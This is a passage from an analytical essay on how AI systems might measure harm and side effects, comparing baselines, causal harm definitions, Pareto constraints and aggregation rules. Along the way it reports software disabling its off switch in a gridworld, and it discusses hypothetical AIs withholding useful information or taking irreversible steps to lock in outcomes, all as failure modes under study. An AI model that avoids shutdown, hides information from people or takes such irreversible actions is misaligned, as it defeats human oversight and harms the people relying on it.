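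This baseline lets an AI undo its own good work without penalty, though an AI that counts only people's losses has no reason to do so. Suppose the AI opens the gate halfway and B, who can now expect 6 points, plants an orchard. Ten years later the AI shuts the gate and the trees die. If B falls back to the 2 points he would have had without the AI's help, he has lost nothing relative to this baseline, though he would surely think the AI had set him back.

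Penalising only losses caused a different problem in a grid where the software could disable an off switch and keep running until it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the software disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalised only losses, but not under the versions that penalised both losses and gains. This is presumably because staying on increases what the software can reach, which a penalty on losses alone doesn't count.

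### Skipping a single step

Offsetting happens because the software is penalized for the same change at every later step. Turner and others had proposed a remedy, now known as stepwise inaction. It compares the actual state with the one that would have followed if the software had skipped only its latest action. The software is then penalized for each change once, when it makes the change. Taking the vase off the belt may still incur a penalty, but putting the vase back does not cancel it.

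A single step is too short for some effects to appear. If the software puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the vase being on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both worlds forward, assuming the software does nothing from then on, and compare the two futures. With this addition, software using their relative reachability penalty avoided both stealing the sushi and offsetting.

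Krakovna and colleagues also describe a case that the stepwise inaction baseline handles badly. An AI is driving a car along a winding road, and the car would crash if the AI did nothing. If the AI spills coffee over the seats, it receives no penalty, because the crash in the baseline would have done that much damage anyway. A better baseline would be a car that keeps following the road, but they concede that this is hard to define without reference to the particular task. A passenger would be counting on the AI to steer, and stepwise inaction doesn't take that reliance into account.

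Researchers have continued to use the baseline. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, applied it to another person as well as to the surroundings. Their grids follow an old Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen into it. The software has to reach a goal square and can smash the vats beside it, one of which may hold a trapped person. It does not know what that person wants. Instead it learns, from its own experience, how valuable each action would be under N randomly generated reward functions, and applies those estimates to the other person's position. Its bonus for helping is

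$$R_{emp}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(Q_i(s^{others}, a) - Q_i(s^{others}, \varnothing)\Big),$$

where Q is the estimated value of an action under one of the random rewards and ∅ stands for doing nothing. A separate penalty, also measured from doing nothing, discourages damage to the surroundings.

In one grid, software with neither a penalty for damage nor a bonus for gains smashed the vat to shorten its route, accidentally rescuing the person about 99 percent of the time. Adding only the penalty cut the rescue rate to 0.3 percent, and adding the bonus as well raised it to 99.8 percent. Under stepwise inaction, doing nothing is never penalized, so an AI that only avoids losses may leave a child in a vat. The rescue harms nobody in these grids, so they do not test what the AI should do when helping one person hurts another.

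### Switching the AI off

Turner's condition uses a baseline in which the AI is off, which can differ from one in which it is on but idle. Suppose the village used to employ a gatekeeper who opened the gate fully every morning, and let him go when it installed the AI. If the AI is idle, the gate stays shut and the farmers get 6 and 2. If somebody switches the AI off, the gatekeeper comes back and they get 3 and 9. Compared with the AI being off, opening the gate fully is the only option that leaves nobody worse off, and even opening it halfway leaves B three points worse off.

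The off state is the right baseline for Turner's question, which is whether people lose by activating the machine. But Turner pointed out that it gives two odd results. If switching on a friendly AI detonates a nuclear bomb through a long chain of accidents, the AI counts as obstructive despite its good intentions. And if leaving an AI off means that a different, hostile AI will soon kill everyone, the first AI can kill them itself without counting as obstructive, because it has not lowered anyone's attainable utility.

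Turner replied that non-obstruction concerns an AI's actual impact, not its intentions. This is a reasonable answer to the bomb case, because the victims are worse off than if the AI had stayed off, and we can say so without blaming the AI. The reply is less convincing when the AI kills people who were doomed anyway. Killing them is terrible whatever the AI intended, even if another killer would otherwise have done it. If two hostile AIs are each ready to kill everyone, neither lowers anyone's attainable utility compared with its own absence, yet everyone dies. Comparing an AI with its absence measures how much difference the AI makes, which is not always a good guide to what it has done to people.

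### A machine that acts at random

Yang and colleagues used a random assistant as their baseline, which has the advantage that neglecting someone can count as making them worse off, as with the bystander trapped in the corner. In the canal example, an AI that chose each of the four options equally often would give each farmer 5 points on average. Compared with that average, opening the gate halfway is the only option that leaves no one worse off.

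Unfortunately, this baseline depends on everything the AI could do, including things it would never do, so an AI capable of more damage is held to a lower standard. Suppose the AI could also drain the canal, poison it or flood the fields, each of which leaves both farmers with nothing. A random choice among the seven options then gives each farmer about 2.9 points on average. Opening the gate fully leaves A with 3, so it no longer counts as a setback for him.

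### When the baseline already contains a wrong

Suppose the gate is shut because A chained it last month, although B had a right to half the flow. If the AI cuts the chain and opens the gate halfway, A falls from 6 points to 5. If the baseline is the shut gate, this counts as a setback for A, even though he took B's water, and an AI that avoids setbacks would protect his theft.

The designer could use the day before the theft as the baseline, but the situation that day may itself result from an older theft, and some wrongs do not show up in the payoffs. Suppose A holds the only key and opens the gate halfway every morning because he likes B. B can expect 6 points, the same as if the water were his by right. But A could stop tomorrow for any reason, so B has to stay on good terms with him. Some political philosophers call this kind of dependence domination. If the AI cuts a second key for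 B, the harvests may not change, but A loses his control over the water. If he valued that control, the only recorded setback is his loss of it.

A natural response is to compare each person's outcome with what that person is entitled to. If B has a right to a half-open gate, the baseline is 5 and 6, regardless of who moved the gate or when. The passenger who was counting on a driver also has a complaint on this view. But entitlements can conflict. If old deeds entitle each farmer to enough water for 6 points, no option honours both deeds, and the AI will set somebody back whatever it does. An entitlement baseline also misses losses that violate nobody's rights. If a thirsty traveller has no right to drink from the canal, an AI that fences her off does not set her back by this standard. The designer also first needs a theory of who is entitled to what, which is often what A and B are arguing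 about.

### Two causal definitions of harm

Two groups of researchers have tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to calculate it. Both start with a causal model, a set of equations that describes how each event depends on others. They use it to work out what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a default action. If the AI took action a in circumstances x and the outcome was y, the harm to the person affected is

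$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, Y_{\bar a}) - U(a, x, y)\} \,\big|\, a, x, y\big].$$

U is the person's utility, ā is the default action, and Y with the subscript ā is the outcome it would have produced. The formula averages how much better off the person would have been under the default, counting cases where she would have been no better off as zero.

In their main example, half of the patients with a disease die if they get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms the 10 percent of patients it kills who would have recovered on their own. But if we take the other treatment as the default, we can calculate from their model that each treatment harms 16 percent of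 patients, even though the treatments' effects haven't changed.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead use a default utility, a level of well-being. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

#### The golf clubs

Both papers discuss someone who considers giving a friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them (Alice and Bob in one paper, Batman and Robin in the other). The friend would have been better off with the clubs, but most people would say he missed a benefit rather than suffered a harm. Richens and colleagues get this result by making "Alice does not give Bob the clubs" the default action. Beckers and colleagues get it by setting the default utility at the level of having no clubs.

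Each group then changes the story to reverse the verdict. In the version by Richens and colleagues, Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs. She is now obliged to hand them over, so handing them over becomes the default action and keeping them harms Bob. In the version by Beckers and colleagues, Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for his caddy, Robin, at the start of every season. Robin has come to expect them, so the default utility rises and Batman harms him by keeping them. Neither change alters the causal model. The verdict reverses only because the default changes, and the default depends on what somebody owes or may reasonably expect.

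The definitions give different verdicts when Richens and colleagues add a thief. Eve plans to rob Bob but will not dare to if he is holding a golf club. Alice, who owes Bob nothing, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. If we measure harm against a default utility, Eve harmed Bob only if that default is higher than the utility of being robbed. But Alice's decision also caused Bob to be robbed, and the same default applies to her, so if Eve harmed him, Alice did too. If we measure harm against default actions instead, we can judge Alice and Eve separately. Alice did what she would have done by default, so she did no harm. This verdict seems better, and it shows an advantage of attaching the default to the person who acts.

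Beckers and colleagues offer their own counterexample, in which a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction much worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor has done no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that here one should compare the drug with no treatment. That is a fair answer, but it means that anyone using the definition has to know which comparison matters. In the golf shop example, Richens and colleagues chose the default based on what Alice was obliged to do.

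At the canal, if the baseline is what each farmer would get under a default action, the AI can always meet it by taking that action. But if the designer sets a default utility separately for each farmer, there may be no action that gives every farmer at least that much.

#### Harm to people who were doomed anyway

Both definitions can lead to the right verdict on an AI that kills people whom a hostile AI would otherwise have killed. Beckers and colleagues illustrate their method with Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But if we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, if we hold fixed that the hostile AI killed nobody, the victims would have lived had the first AI not acted.

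Richens and colleagues can get the same result by leaving chosen causal paths out of the calculation, such as the path by which the first killing prevents the second. But they show that the causal model does not determine which paths to leave out. In one of their cases, a pickpocket takes one dollar from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking two. In another, Bob is about to die under torture, and Alice, who cannot reach him, shoots him so that he dies quickly. The two cases have the same causal model, so Richens and colleagues distinguish them on sensible moral grounds. They think that the pickpocket harmed Bob and that, in the sense that matters, Alice did not, so they ignore the prevented crime in the first case and count it in the second.

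### Can anyone choose a baseline without a moral judgement?

Most of these baselines can be described without moral words. A villager can remember where the gate stood yesterday, and an engineer can work out what would happen with the AI off. Some practical questions also determine which baseline to use. If the village council wants to know what difference its AI makes, it should compare the AI with whatever would replace it.

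Choosing a baseline is a moral judgement when it determines whose losses the AI must avoid. Leaving the gate shut sets back nobody compared with an idle AI. Opening it halfway sets back nobody compared with yesterday, and opening it fully sets back nobody if the gatekeeper would otherwise return. A designer who chooses one of these comparisons is choosing which farmer the AI will protect, and no further fact about the gate can settle that choice. Richens and colleagues leave the default action to whoever applies their definition. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for the default utility because, they say, reasonable people can disagree about it. A designer could defer to the law or to local custom, but that would only pass the judgement to someone else, and deciding to defer is also a moral judgement.

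The AI can still make some comparisons without a baseline. Mending the leak is better than just leaving the gate shut, because A gets 6 points either way and B gets one more. But comparing the options directly is not enough to decide whether to take one point from A to give B four.

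## Can an AI be limited to actions that leave nobody worse off?

Mending the leak costs A nothing, so the AI doesn't have to decide whether B's gain is worth A's loss. A designer could try to avoid that decision altogether by allowing the AI only options of this kind. Suppose there are n affected agents, each with a baseline b. As before, u is an agent's attainable utility under an option o. The AI must then choose from the set

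$$F = \{\, o : u_i(o) \geq b_i \ \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, n \,\}.$$

We can call this the Pareto constraint.

If the baseline is an idle AI, which leaves A with 6 points and B with 2, F contains only leaving the gate shut and mending the leak. The constraint forbids taking one point from A to give B four. It would still forbid taking that point if B stood to gain 4,000 points, or if a hundred farmers were in B's position.

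### The case for the constraint

Each inequality in the constraint concerns a single agent, so the constraint never compares one person with another. If we multiplied all of B's numbers by ten, baseline included, the same options would pass. We therefore don't need the strong assumption that a point means as much to A as to B.

This limit also protects each person from losing so that others can gain. It gives everyone a reason to accept the AI, since nobody can expect to lose by doing so if the AI's forecasts are right. An AI without this limit would have to win over people who know it will sometimes act against them.

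That reason is limited, because it favours the AI over the baseline but not over other AIs. B gets 3 points from an AI that mends the leak, but he may well hold out for one that opens the gate. The constraint also doesn't help the AI choose within F. If the canal has one leak on A's side and another on B's, and there is time to mend only one, the AI can give A 7 points and B 2, or A 6 and B 3. Both are Pareto improvements, but A and B disagree about which is better.

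### What happens as the number of people grows

Suppose an option has a 99 percent chance of leaving each person no worse off, independently of everyone else. The chance that it leaves none of n people worse off is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 percent for 100 people and 0.004 percent for 1,000. An AI that serves a city would almost never find such an option acceptable.

However, the risks may not be independent. The next table gives the chance that the option harms nobody if the risks are independent, if the people in each group of 100 share the same outcome, and if everyone shares the same outcome.

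| Number of people | Independent risks | Groups of 100 | One shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 99% |

In every cell of the table, the option sets back an average of one person in a hundred. The constraint is much easier to satisfy when losses happen together, as when a dam either holds or floods a whole valley, though the risk of a flood that hits everyone is hardly better.

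Competition has the opposite effect. If 100 people apply for 99 places and the AI draws lots, each applicant has a 99 percent chance of a place, but somebody always misses out. When 100 people each face a 1 percent risk, the chance of sparing everyone can therefore be anything from zero to 99 percent.

An AI can also look for better options instead of taking the first one it finds. If it has ten independent options of the kind described, there is about a 99 percent chance that at least one leaves none of the 100 people worse off. With 1,000 people, it would need about 16,000 options for an even chance of finding one.

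In some settings, a deliberate search can find a change that benefits many people and leaves nobody worse off. Many cities assign pupils to schools by deferred acceptance, in which pupils apply down their lists and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority. *Singleton-Attainability and Transparent Access in Matching* (2026) cites a result by Ortega and colleagues that in large markets with random preferences, there is, with high probability, another assignment that makes almost every applicant better off and none worse off. Large numbers help because many pupils hold places they would gladly exchange, whereas two farmers who want the same water have nothing similar to swap.

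#### Finding out who lost

The AI also has to know whether an option would leave anybody worse off, which even a perfect experiment may not reveal. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) considers a test in which half of the users shown the old version of a page click on it, and so do half of those shown the new version. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked on the old version from clicking and led everyone else to click. No amount of data on clicks can distinguish these cases, because nobody sees how the same user would have behaved with the other version.

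Data on different kinds of people can narrow the range. Suppose a new job-counselling scheme raises the share of people who find work from 50 to 51 percent. Half of the participants are young, and their rate falls from 60 to 50 percent, while the rate for older people rises from 40 to 52 percent. The scheme must have kept at least one young person in ten from finding work. It therefore harmed at least 5 percent of all participants, and possibly as many as 45 percent, even though the overall rate rose.

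Kallus found something similar in data from a French experiment. Replacing private job counselling with public counselling would have slightly raised the average rate of re-employment within six months. But once he took the participants' characteristics into account, the lowest possible share of people harmed was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. His analysis indicated that the change would harm some people, but it couldn't identify them.

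#### One person's veto

A single objector can also leave the AI with no improvement to make. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* proposes that if people fail to negotiate an agreement about what a very powerful AI should do, a person drawn at random decides. Its author, davidad, clarified that this person could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence.

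Thomas Cederborg objected with an example. Gregg and Jeff each believe that such an AI would have a duty to punish heretics, and each would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. They define heresy differently, so everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. If the AI punishes somebody, that person is worse off, but if it punishes nobody, Gregg and Jeff are worse off than they would be with no AI. Cederborg argued that there will be at least two people like them among billions.

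Another participant in the discussion replied that people can be compensated. In one example, one fanatic and nine heretics share twenty cakes. The fanatic values each cake he gets at +1 and each cake a heretic gets at −1. If he gets eleven and each heretic gets one, he gains two points and each heretic gains one. In general, a deal is possible as long as the benefits on offer exceed what people would give up to hurt each other. Cederborg answered that no compensation would overcome Gregg's objection. The other participant thought there was about a 20 percent chance that objections like this would rule out every Pareto improvement. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives Cederborg some support, since it describes fanatics as people who see compromise as betrayal and so seem more likely to reject deals with those whose values they oppose.

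A designer could leave out goals that consist of harming others, just as Turner leaves out silly goals. That seems right for Gregg and Jeff. Ben's case is harder, because his wish that the town not build a footbridge is also a wish that Ana fail. The designer would have to make another moral judgement about whose goals count, because the constraint doesn't determine this.

### Collman's objection to Turner

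Joe Collman raised a different problem in reply to Turner's non-obstruction condition, which is a Pareto constraint on the goals one person might have. He thought it was "asking for trouble" to build an AI that prefers (+1, 0, ..., 0) to (−1, +10, ..., +10), where each entry is the change in how well the person can achieve one possible goal. If there are ten goals and each is equally likely to be hers, the first option gains her 0.1 points on average and the second 8.9, so she would surely want the second.

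As with the two farmers, the argument is weaker if the entries belong to different people. But even then, a rule that forbids taking one point from one person, however much nine others would gain, seems to prevent a lot of good.

#### Protecting whatever the baseline favours

Collman's main worry was that, without the AI, people might become very good at shaping the world and then pursue the wrong goal. In his example, they mistakenly create a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles, which they later regret but can't undo. If Turner's set of goals includes that utopia, the AI has to leave people at least as able to achieve it as they would have been without the AI.

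Suppose people could stop and think first, and doing so would help with nearly every other goal but slightly reduce what they could achieve for the hairstyle enthusiasts. The AI can't let them make that trade. Collman pointed out that the AI might even take early, irreversible steps to secure the narrow outcome because it foresees that people would change their minds.

Turner doubted that the default would be so lopsided, because someone who tried hard for a different goal could usually find some reasonable way to pursue it. But he agreed that the condition protects any goal that does unusually well by default, and that we can and should do better. He thought the simplest way was for the AI to empower people broadly. He also suggested comparing the AI with the general state of affairs early in the 21st century instead of literally imagining it switched off.

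Collman didn't think anyone could clearly define a world in which no powerful optimiser ever appears. He also described a case in which one AI allows people to build a second, which then locks in a narrow goal. If we apply non-obstruction again at that point, the first AI must help enforce the locked-in goal or shut down, even if it could still reverse the damage.

#### Withheld information

The constraint can also give an AI a reason to withhold useful information. Suppose a person believes her goal is Q, but it may really be P, and she can't yet tell them apart. Her current plan serves Q perfectly and P only 40 percent as well as possible. The AI knows of a plan that is 99 percent as good for Q and far better for P. Most people would want to hear about it. But if the AI mentions it, she will probably switch, which lowers what she attains for Q by 1 percent, so under a strict constraint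 the AI must not tell her.

Collman suggested comparing the AI's actions with a baseline in which the AI is switched off but people know everything it knows. The AI would then gain nothing by hiding information, because the baseline would already include it. However, he soon doubted this fix, because real people don't know everything the AI knows. If the calculation assumes they do, an AI can pass by creating a situation in which people with its knowledge would thrive but actual people would fail disastrously.

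Turner never meant the concept as a rule for an AI to follow, so these examples don't undermine his use of it, but they are still a reason against building the constraint into an AI.

### A margin for small losses

After they talked, Turner and Collman agreed that there was a problem and that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. Collman's version requires that, for every goal in the set, the person can attain at least 98 percent of what she could have attained with the AI off:

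$$u_i(\text{on}) \geq 0.98\, u_i(\text{off}).$$

This would let the AI mention the plan that is 99 percent as good for Q. It would also let people spend a few thousand years deciding what they want, which Collman thought would probably reduce what they could attain by less than 2 percent. He did not yet know how to calculate the right margin for a given set of goals.

The margin makes no difference at the canal. A must keep at least 5.88 of his 6 points, but opening the gate halfway leaves him with only 5. The AI would need a margin of almost 17 percent to open it halfway, and 50 percent to open it fully.

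A percentage also needs a meaningful zero. If we add 100 points to each of A's outcomes, his preferences stay the same, but he now falls from 106 to 105, a loss of less than 1 percent. The strict constraint avoids this problem because adding the same amount to both sides of an inequality doesn't affect whether it holds. To use a percentage margin, the designer must at least decide, separately for each person, what counts as having nothing.

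#### Small losses add up

Suppose the AI makes 50 decisions, each of which costs A 2 percent of what he could then attain. If the baseline resets before every decision, each one passes. Together they leave him with

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36,$$

or about 36 percent of his starting level. He began with 6 points and now has 2.2.

The designer could instead compare every decision with A's original 6 points, so that the AI's decisions never take him below 5.88. But a fixed baseline doesn't protect anything people acquire later, such as the orchard B planted after the AI opened the gate. If the baseline could rise but never fall, the AI would have to make up for losses it didn't cause, as when a rival takes A's customers. It might be better to record the losses the AI causes each person and limit each person's total over, say, a year. The AI would then need a reliable way to tell which losses it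 caused.

The same arithmetic applies to 50 different AIs that each leave A 2 percent worse off, so limiting each AI separately does not protect him either. Turner recognised more generally that a group of AIs may steer the world in a bad direction even though each of them is non-obstructive. He compared this to random variables, which can be independent in every pair without being independent as a group.

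Turner imagined a series of AIs that each try to get people to click on advertisements. The first makes it slightly harder for everyone to get what they want. By the end, people have lost so much control that activating the last one makes little further difference. A weak but well-meaning AI activated after that barely helps, yet it still counts as non-obstructive. Turner used the example to argue that the baseline should be the world before any of these AIs existed.

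### Paying people for their losses

A change that would leave some people worse off can become a Pareto improvement if they receive compensation. Suppose B can give A part of his harvest, and a point of harvest is worth the same to both. Opening the gate fully lowers A's harvest from 6 points to 3 and raises B's from 2 to 9. If B then gives A between three and seven points, neither is worse off than with the gate shut. The AI could make this compensation a condition of opening the gate.

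The plan doesn't require points to be comparable, as long as B owns something that B would trade for the water and A would accept in return. But the constraint doesn't determine how much B pays. A payment of three leaves both farmers with 6, so B gets the whole benefit, while a payment of seven leaves A with 10 and B with 2, so the whole benefit goes to A.

Bargaining over the price gives A a reason to exaggerate his loss and B a reason to play down his gain, and the AI may have no way to check either claim. Money can't make up for some losses, such as the flooding of a family grave. If A is better off only because he chained the gate and stole B's water, B has to pay him to get the water back.

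#### When nobody knows what would have happened

Compensation is also hard to calculate if people disagree about the baseline. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. If each expects the other to swerve, both will think they are giving something up by agreeing to take turns swerving.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study agreements that avoid this difficulty. The players first commit to turning each result of a symbolic version of the game into real actions and payments that leave neither of them worse off than that result would have in the original game. They then make their usual choices in the symbolic version.

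| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. The extra value comes from another move available to the second player, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and her 0. She would never concede in the original game, because swerving is always better for her, but under the agreement she can concede and receive part of the 8. For example, if the first player dares and the second swerves in the symbolic game, she concedes in the real game and he pays her 3, which leaves him with 5 and her with 3. If both dare in the symbolic game, they enter a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve, so each has an expected payoff of −2.

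The new payoffs have the same strategic structure as the old ones, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players would make the same choices. If so, both players do at least as well as they would have under the old payoffs, whatever those choices are, and they don't need to agree in advance on what they would have chosen. An AI mediating between people in conflict could use such an agreement without predicting how the conflict would otherwise end.

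Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of agreement on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made agreements in symbolic games much more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make it harder for the players to choose between the possible agreements, since each could demand a larger share. In pure conflict, there is nothing extra to share. If Ana's chance of getting the footbridge is exactly Ben's chance of losing, they can make a deal only if they also care about something else.

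### Compensation that nobody pays

Economists have often used a weaker test, versions of which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. It counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Fully opening the gate passes this test, because B gains enough to make up for A's three points. The AI could then open the gate and leave A with half his former harvest, without compensation.

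This makes many more options acceptable, but it gives up most of what made the Pareto constraint attractive, because A loses so that B can gain and has no reason to accept the AI. A possible defence is that the AI will make many decisions, so someone who loses from one will gain from others. That is plausible if the losses fall at random, but if A's field is always on the wrong side of the gate, he may lose every time.

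Tibor Scitovsky pointed out in 1941 that the test can also contradict itself. Suppose the position of the gate determines which crops succeed.

| Gate | A's harvest | B's harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Shut | 2 sacks of wheat | 1 sack of beans |
| Open | 1 sack of wheat | 2 sacks of beans |

Each farmer prefers a sack of wheat and a sack of beans to two sacks of his own crop, and prefers two sacks of his own crop to one.

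If the gate starts out shut and the AI opens it, B could give A a sack of beans. A would then have one sack of wheat and one of beans, which he prefers to his original two sacks of wheat, and B would still have one sack of beans. The winner could more than compensate the loser, so opening the gate is an improvement.

If the gate starts open and the AI shuts it, A could give B a sack of wheat. B would have one sack of each, which he prefers to two sacks of beans, and A would still have one sack of wheat. Shutting the gate is therefore an improvement too, so an AI that followed the test would open and shut it for ever.

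The contradiction arises because the payments are only imaginary. If B actually handed over the beans, the cycle could not start, because a series of changes that each leave somebody better off and nobody worse off can never return to the starting point. Scitovsky's remedy was to accept a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails it. This stops the AI from going back and forth, but in this example it gives no reason to prefer either position of the gate.

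### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lose

Another way to relax the constraint is to judge people's prospects before the outcome is known, or *ex ante*. A policy π then passes if

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(\pi) \mid I] \geq \mathbb{E}[b_i \mid I] \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where I is the information available when we make the judgement. Suppose A and B are about to draw lots for the two fields. Like the farmer with two possible crops, each can expect 4 points with the gate shut and 6 with it fully open, so both would choose to open it. After the draw, the policy costs whoever gets A's field three points.

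This version doesn't become stricter as the number of people grows. Suppose a policy gives each person a 99 percent chance of gaining one point and a 1 percent chance of losing ten. Each person's expected gain is 0.89 points, so the policy passes whether it affects ten people or ten million. If it affects 1,000, about ten will lose ten points each.

Those ten people may not be satisfied to hear that they once had good prospects. The pedestrian in front of Kamm's ambulance may not be satisfied either, although the town's purchase of the ambulance raised everyone's chance of survival, including hers.

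A supporter of the ambulance policy can reply that the victim benefited from it like everyone else until she stood in the ambulance's way. If the AI abandoned the policy whenever it could identify a victim, nobody would get the lower risk. This reply is strong if the townspeople knew about the policy, agreed to it and faced equal risk, but much weaker if the AI decided for them what they would have accepted.

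Better forecasting makes this problem worse. If the AI can predict whom the ambulance will run over, the policy fails the test when judged by the AI's information, even though it still passes when judged by the townspeople's. If the designer uses the townspeople's information, the AI can satisfy the constraint by not telling them what it knows.

People may also agree to something only because they are mistaken. Suppose Ana and Ben can either accept a narrow footbridge, which each values at 0.6, or hold a vote that is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Each is 80 percent sure of winning, so both prefer the vote. But their chances can't add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one of them has no more than an even chance and would do better with the footbridge. An AI limited to actions that leave nobody worse off would therefore have to refuse the vote if it relied on any consistent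 estimate of their chances, even though both of them want the vote and expect to gain from it.

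## How can an AI weigh one person's loss against another's gain?

An AI that is not allowed to leave anyone worse off keeps the gate shut and fixes the leak, so B ends up with 3 points. Taking one point from A would have raised B's score to 6. To justify taking that point, a designer needs an aggregation rule, which combines the gains and losses of several agents into one ranking of options.

### The main rules at the canal

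Four rules come up often in economics and in work on AI:

- The plain sum adds up everyone's attainable utility.
- The worst-off rule ranks an option by the utility of whoever does worst under it. Economists often link it with the philosopher John Rawls.
- The product rule multiplies the utilities. It comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining.
- The loss-only rule counts each agent's utility only up to the baseline, so gains above the baseline add nothing.

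The next table applies them to the canal, with an idle AI as the baseline for the loss-only rule.

| Option | Payoffs (A, B) | Sum | Worst-off | Product | Loss-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gate shut | 6, 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Open it fully | 3, 9 | 12 | 3 | 27 | 5 |
| Open it halfway | 5, 6 | 11 | 5 | 30 | 7 |
| Keep it shut and mend a leak | 6, 3 | 9 | 3 | 18 | 8 |

With the plain sum, the AI opens the gate fully because B gains more than A loses. With the worst-off rule or the product rule, it opens the gate halfway. Going from half open to fully open lowers the product because it cuts A's payoff by 40 percent and raises B's by 50 percent, which multiplies the product by 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9. With the loss-only rule, leaving the gate shut and mending the leak are tied.

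A designer can also add up the payoffs but count A's more heavily than B's. If A's weight is w and B's is 1, an option scores

$$w\,u_A + u_B.$$

Opening the gate fully scores 3w + 9, opening it halfway 5w + 6, and mending the leak 6w + 3. The AI therefore opens the gate fully if w is below 1.5, opens it halfway if w is between 1.5 and 3, and mends the leak if w is above 3. By choosing w, the designer can get any result except leaving the gate shut and the leak unmended.

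The AI could instead count every loss more heavily than a gain, whoever suffers it. If the baseline is the shut gate, only A can lose, so this has the same effect as giving A more weight, and the thresholds are again 1.5 and 3. But if the baseline is yesterday, when the gate stood half open, the AI opens it halfway for any weight on losses above 1.5. Weighting losses therefore brings back the problem of choosing a baseline, which giving a person more weight avoids.

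### Is a point to A worth a point to B?

All these results assume that the farmers' points are comparable. Many economists have rejected such comparisons since the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. A's choices reveal which options he prefers and what gambles he would accept. His choices would stay the same if we doubled all his numbers or added ten to each, but the AI's choice might change.

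| Change to A's numbers | Plain sum | Worst-off rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fully open | Half open | Half open |
| Double them | Half open | Fully or half open (tie) | Half open |
| Add ten to each | Fully open | Fully open | Fully open |

The plain sum needs a common unit, so that a gain of one point means the same for both farmers. The worst-off rule needs a way to tell which farmer is at the lower level. The product rule works without a common unit, but each farmer's scale must have a meaningful zero.

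Nash set the zero at what each person would get if the bargaining failed. If the gate would then stay shut, the product rule can no longer justify taking anything from A, because no option gives both farmers a gain. Opening the gate halfway gives −1 × 4 = −4, and mending the leak gives 0 × 1 = 0.

A designer could instead give everyone the same scale, with 0 for a person's worst option and 1 for the best. Opening the gate halfway is then worth about 0.67 to A and 0.57 to B, the highest total of any option. But if the AI could also poison the canal and leave both farmers with nothing, the bottom of each scale would move, and opening the gate fully would tie with opening it halfway. As with the random baseline, an option the AI would never choose affects the result. The common scale also gives someone with a mild preference the same range as someone whose life is at stake.

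#### Using only rankings

In *Policy Aggregation* (2024), Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia avoid comparing people's utilities by using only how each person ranks the AI's possible policies. Multiplying a person's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change that ranking. They describe a policy by how often the AI takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each person's expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies.

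Voting methods usually count the options that a voter ranks below a given one. A solid contains infinitely many policies, so *Policy Aggregation* measures volumes instead. A region's share of the total volume is the chance that a random policy falls inside it. We can therefore say that a policy is better for Ana than 80 percent of the alternatives, and better for Ben than 60 percent, without specifying how much either of them cares.

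The disadvantage of rankings is that they leave out how much is at stake. Suppose A and B vote on the four options at the canal. Each farmer gives an option one point for every option ranked below it and half a point for every tie. Mending the leak wins with 3.5 points, against 3 for opening the gate fully, 3 for opening it halfway and 2.5 for leaving it shut. The result would be the same if a harvest of 3 meant that B starved and a harvest of 6 meant that he lived comfortably, so an AI that knew this and followed the vote would be ignoring the most important fact in the case.

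Rough comparisons between people are often easy and don't require a theory of utility. A lost meal matters more to a starving man than to a well-fed one. Closer cases are harder for an AI because the result can depend on the scale it uses to measure each person's gains and losses.

### Caring coefficients

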